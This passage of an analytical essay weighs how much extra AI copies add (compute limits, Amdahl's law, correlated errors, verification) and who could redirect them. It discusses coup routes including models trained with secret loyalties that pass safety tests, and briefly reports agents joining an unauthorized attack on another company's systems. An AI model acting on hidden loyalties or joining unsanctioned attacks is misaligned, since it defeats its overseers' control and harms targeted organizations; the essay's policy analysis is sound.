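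The tenfold growth in demand is the least certain number. It comes from the tokens that Google and other companies processed, so it measures use and leaves out unmet demand. If use grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, companies must have made up the difference with idle chips, chips from other uses, or models that need less compute per token. Epoch AI thinks that smaller and more efficient models explain much of the difference, and notes that lower prices encouraged people to use more.

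Epoch AI also estimated demand from programmers, who are among the heaviest users. The world has about 30 million programmers, and 47 percent of those surveyed in 2025 used AI every day. If all the daily users consumed as much as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate running Kimi K2.6 with long contexts.

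A shortage can return quickly if demand does grow that much faster. If users needed half of the available capacity today and their needs grew tenfold per year, they would need all of it in about eight months with capacity growing 3.4-fold per year, or about eleven months with capacity growing 4.6-fold.

The largest AI companies can get around this limit for a while by outbidding other users for chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, few other users would be left to outbid, and the companies could add copies only as fast as factories make chips and engineers reduce the compute each copy needs.

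## How much each additional copy adds

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that twice as many copies do twice as much work. That is about right when there are enough separate jobs, such as insurance claims, for every copy to have its own. But if an owner puts a large number of copies on a single problem, such as a proof, a new drug or an overdue software project, the thousandth copy may add very little. Some steps have to wait for others, the copies tend to make the same mistakes, and the work may need things that nobody can copy.

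### Steps that have to wait

Suppose one agent needs 100 hours to translate a long technical manual. It spends five of them choosing terminology at the start and checking the whole text at the end. It spends the other 95 hours translating chapters, which different copies could do at the same time. With 1,000 copies, the chapters take less than six minutes, but the whole job still takes just over five hours.

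Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument about processors in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* copies, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

For the manual, this is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6.

| Copies | Speed-up if 50% is divisible | If 95% is divisible | If 99% is divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
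| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 100 |

The extra copies needn't sit idle for those five hours, because the operator can give them other work as soon as they finish their chapters, whereas few human translators would accept a job that lasts six minutes. The law also assumes a job of fixed size, but an operator with more copies might have the manual translated into forty languages instead of one.

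Another way around the law is to run the undivided steps on faster copies. In Dean's example, the owner could use the same chips to run far fewer copies, each 30 times as fast, and the five hours would become ten minutes.

### The cost of working as a team

Amdahl's law leaves out the time that copies spend communicating, which was one reason Brooks gave for why extra programmers can delay a late project. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this overhead by comparing single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total compute. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated among themselves, and some did both. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers.

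| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Working from a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Teams did so well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at the effect on its operations. To craft a wall in the game, an agent has to look up the recipe, put the stone in place, and then craft, and each step depends on the one before. One team assigned an agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The worst teams at this task, whose agents didn't communicate, succeeded 70 percent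 less often than a single agent.

The average effect of using a team, across all tasks and kinds of team, was −0.3 percent. The teams had to share the compute that a single agent had to itself, so an owner who adds chips along with the copies should do better. The experiment does show that dividing a job among agents has drawbacks, which can outweigh the benefits.

The cost also grew faster than the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) with

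turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. By this formula a team of six needs about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, compared with 7.2 for one agent. These are extrapolations from small teams, and the kind of team matters a great deal. With three agents, separate workers took 11.4 turns on average and debaters took 26.1.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a study of agents that build web applications together, found a similar pattern in November 2026. Agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more, so total token use rose faster than the number of agents. Eight is unlikely to be the right number for other jobs, but a software team of 1,000 copies would presumably need to be split into many small teams with little to discuss.

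### Copies that make the same mistakes

An owner can have many copies each do a whole job, rather than a share of it, and combine their answers. If 1,000 people estimate the cost of a bridge, some will guess too high and others too low, and most of these errors cancel in the average. But copies of one model have the same training. If their training data contains mostly old steel prices, they will all guess too low, and averaging won't correct that error.

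The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors of two copies move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the variance of the average of *N* estimates is

(σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

For unrelated errors it would be σ²/*N*. The *N* copies are therefore worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 1,000 copies are worth 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. Ten copies are already worth 2.7, so the other 990 add only 0.6 between them. However many copies there are, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ.

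Survey statisticians have long used this formula because interviewing five members of one household reveals less than interviewing five strangers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply it to repeated attempts by an AI model. They stress that it holds only for averages, such as an estimate of how often the model succeeds. It doesn't limit the chance that at least one of many copies gets a problem right.

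Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested averaging and voting with teams of up to 30 copies. The 13 open models they used had 3 to 20 billion weights, which is small by current standards. On questions asking for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity, averaging reduced the error by only about 6 percent. About 87 percent of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared on a given question.

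Voting didn't help much either. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3 percent of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right 54.4 percent of the time, but having the agents answer separately and vote closed almost none of that gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. At least one of 30 copies will almost certainly be right, but adding more copies to the vote makes the most common wrong answer more likely to win.

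Letting each copy discuss its answers with one other copy raised accuracy by 26.5 points, and discussion with 29 others raised it by almost the same amount, 26.6 points, on the same problems. Part of the gain probably came from the chance to reason, because the copies had been told to answer before reasoning.

A placebo test in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Some agents debated by reading one another's answers, some reread their own earlier answers, and some saw only answers to unrelated questions. On mathematics problems, agents that saw unrelated answers did about as well as those that reread their own, and debate added little. On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 copies that debated gave no greater variety of answers than a single copy. So an owner who wants a second opinion may do just as well by asking the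 same copy twice.

### Different prompts and different models

One remedy is to give each copy different instructions. In a contract review, one copy could argue for the buyer, another could argue for the seller, and a third could look only for missing dates. This spreads the copies over different parts of the problem, but it can't give them knowledge that the model lacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing the prompts did not make a model's code more varied.

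Another remedy is to mix models from different companies, since their errors might differ more. The table shows how much independent judgement several groups have found in such panels. The figure for forecasts is calculated from the correlation.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models forecasting events (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 5 models classifying software packages | 0.52 | 1.6 |
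| 9 models judging how sentences relate | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 models judging AI answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The forecasts come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about events that had already happened. The correlation among people is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the difference may come from the method, since an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, and the figure for people comes from other research. The models are also old.

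The software figure is from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026). The nine judges are from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that the last four added only 0.22 of a vote between them. The ten judges are from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which also found that a panel of 16 models from five families was worth about 4.7 independent judges. Mixing models is clearly better than copying one, but a mixed panel is still worth far fewer independent judges than the number of models in it.

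Better models don't seem to solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. A few questions may have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which would lead good models to choose the same option marked wrong. But the pattern also appeared when models rated job applicants.

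In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Twenty firms that use AI to screen applicants provide far fewer than twenty independent chances. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job, so a high rejection rate isn't wrong in itself.

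A mixed team also has weaker members. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one, except when making rough estimates, where a team of five small models beat every member. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web searches. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than comparable teams that used only the stronger model. Mixing models also makes the team less fungible, because the operator has to keep several sets of weights loaded and the members are no longer all interchangeable.

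### When one success is enough

Shared errors matter much less if a computer can recognize a correct answer. A thousand locksmiths who try a thousand keys don't need to vote on which one fits. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1 percent, this is 63 percent for 100 attempts and over 99.99 percent for 1,000.

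*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help a model fix real faults in public software, using each project's own tests to check the repairs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent and cost $51.

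These gains are large but much smaller than the formula predicts. If every fault had a 15.9 percent chance of a successful repair, 20 attempts would have fixed 97 percent of them. But some faults are easy and others are nearly impossible for the model, so most extra attempts go to faults it will never fix. Bay and Yearick show that under a common assumption about how difficulty varies, the unsolved share falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard problems there are. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of copies solves about 19 percent of the remaining problems.

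The same thing happens with current models. According to *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 29 game-building tasks at the first attempt. A second attempt at each task brought the total to 17, and a third brought it to 18. Three independent attempts with the same success rate would have completed about 22. The model completed ten of the 18 tasks on every attempt, so extra copies added nothing on those.

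Without a reliable way to check the answers, the owner has to choose among them. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition mathematics problems, it produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 percent of problems within 100 attempts and for 98.4 percent within 10,000. But over the same increase in attempts, the share of problems answered correctly by the best selection method, either voting or a model trained to score answers, rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

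Later work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with up to 16 attempts per task. The chance that at least one attempt was correct kept rising, but neither voting nor a stronger model, GPT-5, could reliably identify a correct one. A good judge can still help. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights proposed several actions at each step of a task, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose one. Doubling the number of proposals from four to eight raised the pair's success rate from 64.6 to 68.0 percent.

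Automatic checks also make mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of attempts at a hard programming task are correct, and the tests wrongly accept 1 percent of the incorrect ones. About half of the programs that pass will be wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that share. If half of the attempts were correct, 99 percent of the programs that pass would be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that false passes limit how accurate repeated attempts can become, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

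Proof-checking software such as Lean comes closest to a perfect check, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Where software can't grade the work, the owner can still generate 1,000 versions in a few minutes, but somebody has to read them.

### Inputs that nobody can copy

Even copies that never made mistakes would need other things to work with. A hospital with a perfect diagnostic system still has only so many beds and operating theatres. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. They divide production into a physical part, *P*, and an intelligence part, *I*. The physical part includes skilled work that someone has to do in person, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Total output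 is

*Y* = (τ*P^r* + (1 − τ)*I^r*)^(1/*r*),

where τ is the weight of the physical part and *r* measures how easily one part can replace the other. If *r* is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a kitchen. Output then approaches a ceiling when *I* grows and *P* stays the same.

With τ = 0.5 and *r* = −1, for example, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*P* + 0.5/*I*).

If *P* and *I* both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling intelligence alone raises output to 1.33, and multiplying it by 1,000 raises output to just under 2. This is Amdahl's law for a job that is 50 percent divisible, with physical work in place of the steps that can't be divided.

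The result depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 0.5, meaning that intelligence could often replace physical work, multiplying intelligence by 1,000 would raise output 266-fold. Kording and Marinescu base their main estimate on how labour and machines combine in manufacturing, where the two are complements. They think much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers comes from different assumptions about *r*.

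Their evidence that intelligence saturates is suggestive but indirect. They point out that research produces less progress per researcher than it used to, and that computers never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. They also cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time. But research may be getting harder because people have already made the easy discoveries, which is a different problem from a lack of physical inputs. The chatbot figures come from early tools that could do far less than current agents, so the savings might be small because the models were weak, not because the value of intelligence has a ceiling.

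The physical part can also grow. Copies could design better factories or get more out of existing ones, and over a decade this might raise *P* a good deal. The argument for a ceiling is strongest over months, when an owner has redirected 100,000 copies to drug research but nobody has built the laboratories to test their ideas.

Some scarce inputs are digital. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments rather than researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who thought the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. If AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments, each extra copy leaves less compute for testing ideas. The essay concludes that a company should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers.

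That conclusion seems too strong. An AI researcher with ordinary ideas could still find a bug before an expensive experiment starts, or rewrite the software so the experiment uses half as many chips. But the argument shows that the right number of copies can be well below the number that would fit on the chips.

### Agents at work in 2026

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported that he had used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for a different programming language or system. Few large jobs suit copies better, because different agents can rewrite different parts, the old program shows what each part should do, and existing tests can catch many of the mistakes. Writing a new program would have required more decisions that the agents could not make separately.

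Unsolved mathematics problems have been much harder to solve by adding attempts. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, models solved 2 of 68 on a fixed budget. All attempts together reportedly solved five and cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution. That could be a good price for an important problem, but the owner can't know in advance which problems the models will solve.

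Anthropic reported running 30,000 agents simultaneously in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, reported that its research staff logged 3.1 days of agent work for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August. The typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, and the median researcher's spending on inference had risen from $14 a day in late March to more than $600. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much the agents ran, not how much they discovered. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

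The agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, so researchers' time may limit how many agents are useful. Suppose each task needs half an hour of a researcher's attention. A researcher who works eight hours can then supervise only 16 tasks a day, even if the company has chips for 16,000 agents. Extra copies would become useful again if models needed less help or if other agents could supervise them reliably.

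A similar limit may explain why software companies' code output has grown much more than their output of new products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. By Amdahl's law, these figures would fit if AI had sped up only the writing of code and that made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release, with review, testing and decisions about what to build making up the rest. This estimate is rough because 180 percent is the top of the range and releases vary in size. Downloads did not rise correspondingly either, perhaps because users had no more time to try software.

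## Who can redirect the copies, and what power that gives

Copies of an AI model usually work for many customers with different goals at once. But whoever controls the model could give every copy the same goal and have a large skilled workforce within hours, without having to recruit or persuade the copies. How much power this gives depends on what the copies can do and who could stop them.

### Turning a commercial workforce to one goal

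Suppose a developer runs a million instances for its customers and redirects them all to search for security flaws in another country's computer systems. At the prices Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, giving them all the same 100,000-token briefing would cost about $20,000 if they could reuse one KV cache, or $800,000 if each had to process it separately. A government that wanted even 10,000 human specialists would have to hire them away from other employers, check their backgrounds and wait for them to work out their notice.

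Lost business would cost the developer far more than the briefings would. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so ignoring its customers for a month would have cost it about $2.7 billion, and the customers would have noticed immediately. But a developer could redirect the compute it uses for research, training and internal work without any customer noticing, and at Anthropic that is most of the compute.

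AI research is the most convenient goal, because the developer already has the chips and software, and any success improves the copies. Cyber operations are also close to commercial work, since looking for flaws to repair can reveal ways to break in. Copies can reach many targets over the internet.

Copies would be harder to use for building weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but some 84,500 of them were construction workers and 40,500 operated the plants. Copies could have taken over the work of only the remaining few thousand. They would also need the right skills, because copying a model doesn't add skills it lacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological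 weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also rated the model well below its own human researchers at AI research.

Several parties usually share control of a large model. Anthropic holds Claude's weights, but it rents much of its computing capacity from companies such as Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which could cut off its access. Anthropic also needs employees to carry out any order to redirect the copies, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist.

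### Fewer people who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many other people, who could refuse, and that advanced AI could remove this need. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, for example, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

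Unwillingness can make people hard to redirect even when they need no retraining. An army can move a soldier from guarding a border to guarding a parliament in an afternoon, but it may not be able to make him fire on the people inside. If a ruler could replace the soldier with a machine that obeys any order, this obstacle would disappear.

Secrecy would also become easier. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

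0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model would make correlated decisions. In the extreme case, where either all of them would expose the plot or none would, the chance that none does is 99 percent. The same correlation can protect the public. If a developer has trained a model to refuse this kind of work, a plotter may not find 1,000 willing copies among a million. But anyone who controls the weights can retrain the model until it obeys.

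Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could train systems with a secret loyalty that pass safety tests and act on that loyalty later. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI that is better than people at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Fungibility matters most for the third route, because the insiders could move the same copies between these jobs as their plan required.

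Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument is about AI that outperforms human experts, which current models don't do in most real jobs. Replacing soldiers would also require building robots. The argument is more convincing for work that people already do at a computer, such as surveillance, censorship and administration. The three recommend that AI companies forbid such uses and enforce the ban on their own leaders, check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one company.

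### Two products with the same weights

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with identical weights. Fable is on general sale and has safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Business customers can also use Mythos through a product that scans their own programs for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic's policy determines what the copies may do, so a virologist whose request Fable blocks needs Anthropic's permission rather than a more capable model.

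Part of the safeguard is separate software that checks requests. When Fable 5, an earlier version, came out in June, it passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could not complete the dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Such filters also block some harmless work. Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so if a company retargets it to test its own network, the filters may block some of the copies' requests.

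These safeguards limit customers much more than they limit Anthropic. The company can change them at any time, and during development it makes a version of the model without safeguards for testing. A customer with Mythos may not need to change anything to redirect it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to believe users who claimed authorization they could not prove.

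Owning the weights and the chips doesn't guarantee control of the copies, because copies can also turn to a common goal that nobody authorized. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one attack on another company's systems in July.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude was the first AI model approved for the American military's classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department could not agree on how the military could use it. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

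On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

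The department had little leverage as a customer. Its contract was worth up to $200 million, while Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion by May. Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. A federal judge later remarked that Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

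The department had made the designation under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, the California judge struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called the company a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

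Both sides learned how hard it is to replace a model that an organization has built its work around. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, said in March that certifying a replacement for a system in use could take 12 to 18 months. A department memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology and exempted only critical work that had no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

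The model's weights were easier to replace than the tools built around them. Maven, the software that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained many prompts and automated procedures that engineers had built with Claude. One person familiar with the matter told Military Times that Maven's supplier, Palantir, would have to rebuild parts of it for another model. Developers could lose agents they had made to search large collections of data. Some staff went back to working by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

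Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that he expected to finish the move that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with its work told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in military operations against Iran, and several said it was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

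The change therefore took a little over seven months, longer than the president allowed but much less than Saunders had feared. His estimate may have been right for ordinary purchases, but the president had ordered this change, and by 1 May the department had agreements with Google, xAI and six other companies to use their products on classified systems. Michael, who called the switch easy, and the contractors, who called it hard, both had reason to say so. The missed deadline is probably the best evidence of how hard it was, since the department had every incentive to meet it.

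Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, because the leading company changes so often. He proposed buying from several companies, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend. But they would like one effect of this less: a company's refusal to let its model do something limits a customer much less when the customer already has three others installed.

The government can stop copies much faster than it can redirect them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, and they did not return until the government lifted the order on 30 June, the Congressional Research Service reports.

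A developer also loses some control once a customer runs the model on its own machines. The government argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to the copies on the government's classified networks, but the judge in California found that it had none. Without access, Anthropic also could not watch what those copies did. Compliance with its contract would depend on the customer's honesty and on whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights.

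### Approval and testing

In regulated fields, an organization may need approval before it uses a model for a new task. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, clears medical software for a stated use. A company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans can't start selling it for finding breast cancer just because the model is good at that too.

One approval can cover any number of identical copies of a program, whereas every new surgeon needs a licence. But a new version of a model may need more tests, while a surgeon who learns something new keeps the same licence. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a hospital or an army that waited 12 to 18 months for approval could use only models that were several versions old. Regulators can reduce the delay by approving some planned changes in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration has had guidance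 for doing this with AI software since 2024.

Even when a model is approved, restrictions may keep its users from redirecting it to many tasks. One American official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The military's own AI platform gave the official access to a model but didn't allow building agents or connecting the model to an inbox.

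Such rules slow down only the people who obey them. A group planning a coup wouldn't apply for certification, and a government at war can waive its own tests. Requiring approval therefore strongly limits the movement of AI into hospitals and banks, but only weakly limits the uses that worry Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

### Rivals with copies of their own

If a developer turned all its copies to one goal, others would still have AI copies of their own. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. If that is right, a skill that gives one company an advantage in January will be available to its competitors, and to most governments, by about May.

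Four months is a short lead for projects that need factories or laboratories, but it may be long enough for a cyberattack, which can do its damage in days. Insiders can also use a model before its release, so their lead is longer than public figures indicate. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public only in June. It used the interval for defence, letting the partners look for flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools, but a less scrupulous company could use such an interval to launch attacks.

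Open weights give many rivals access to an equally good model, but they also need chips to run it. A group with 1 percent of the computing capacity can run about 1 percent as many copies.

Rivals' copies seem to protect well against a single company but less well against a government. A government can give orders to every developer in its territory, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed. According to the Congressional Research Service, other countries responded to that order by renewing their efforts to rely less on American technology. If they succeed, more governments will have copies that Washington can't switch off, though their citizens may be no safer from their own governments.

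### Power over whom, and to do what

Baldwin's demand that claims about power specify a scope and a domain applies to cognition as much as to tanks. He would have asked what the owner of the copies could get other people to do. A million agents that write excellent software might let their owner break into a rival's network, but they would not necessarily get a neighbouring country to lower its tariffs or a parliament to pass a law.

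The Pentagon dispute fits his account well. Even the world's most powerful military could not get Anthropic to give up two restrictions on Claude's use. It had a different kind of power, which was to cancel contracts and keep Claude out of defence work. Anthropic's power was just as narrow. It could refuse certain military uses of Claude, but it could not keep the military from going to OpenAI.

The best reply is that cognition, unlike most weapons, can produce other resources. Copies could earn money from customers one week and write legal arguments, propaganda or attack software the next. In this respect, AI is more like money and information than like nuclear bombers.

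But some things are hard to produce with cognition alone. On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that hardly anyone else can match. Smith argues that nobody can steal the method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, who don't always know they are using them. An owner with a million copies of an AI could not quickly replace such a supplier. Smith expects AI to weaken this barrier eventually, if companies record their employees' work with cameras and sensors and let AI suggest improvements. But that requires the employees' cooperation, and many of the suggestions would fail when tried.

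The difficulty of predicting politics may also limit the power that copies give. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much depends on chance. If they are right, the copies could give a would-be ruler better tools without making him much better at judging whether the army will support him.

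### Why so little has changed

Smith wrote in September 2026 that machines are now smarter than people, but "the world remains much the same". People commute to the same jobs, employment has not fallen significantly, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. If control of cheap, movable cognition gave anyone enormous power, one might expect more signs of it by now.

One explanation he considers is that extra intelligence has diminishing returns. But he also answers his own observation well, arguing that AI can be valuable because it can be copied, even if it never becomes much smarter than people. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas a country can build data centres whenever it is willing to invest. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city.

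Employment and productivity are also poor measures of the danger, because they reflect what happens when millions of customers use AI for separate purposes. Someone who looked only at economic statistics before August 1945 would have missed the Manhattan Project, which had no visible effect on American living standards.

Smith's observation is still good evidence about current models. If copies could already replace most specialists, employers would probably be using them that way, and the employment figures would look different. Someone who redirected copies of today's models to one goal would have a very large workforce that is excellent at software and mathematics, is unreliable at much else, and still needs people to check its work.
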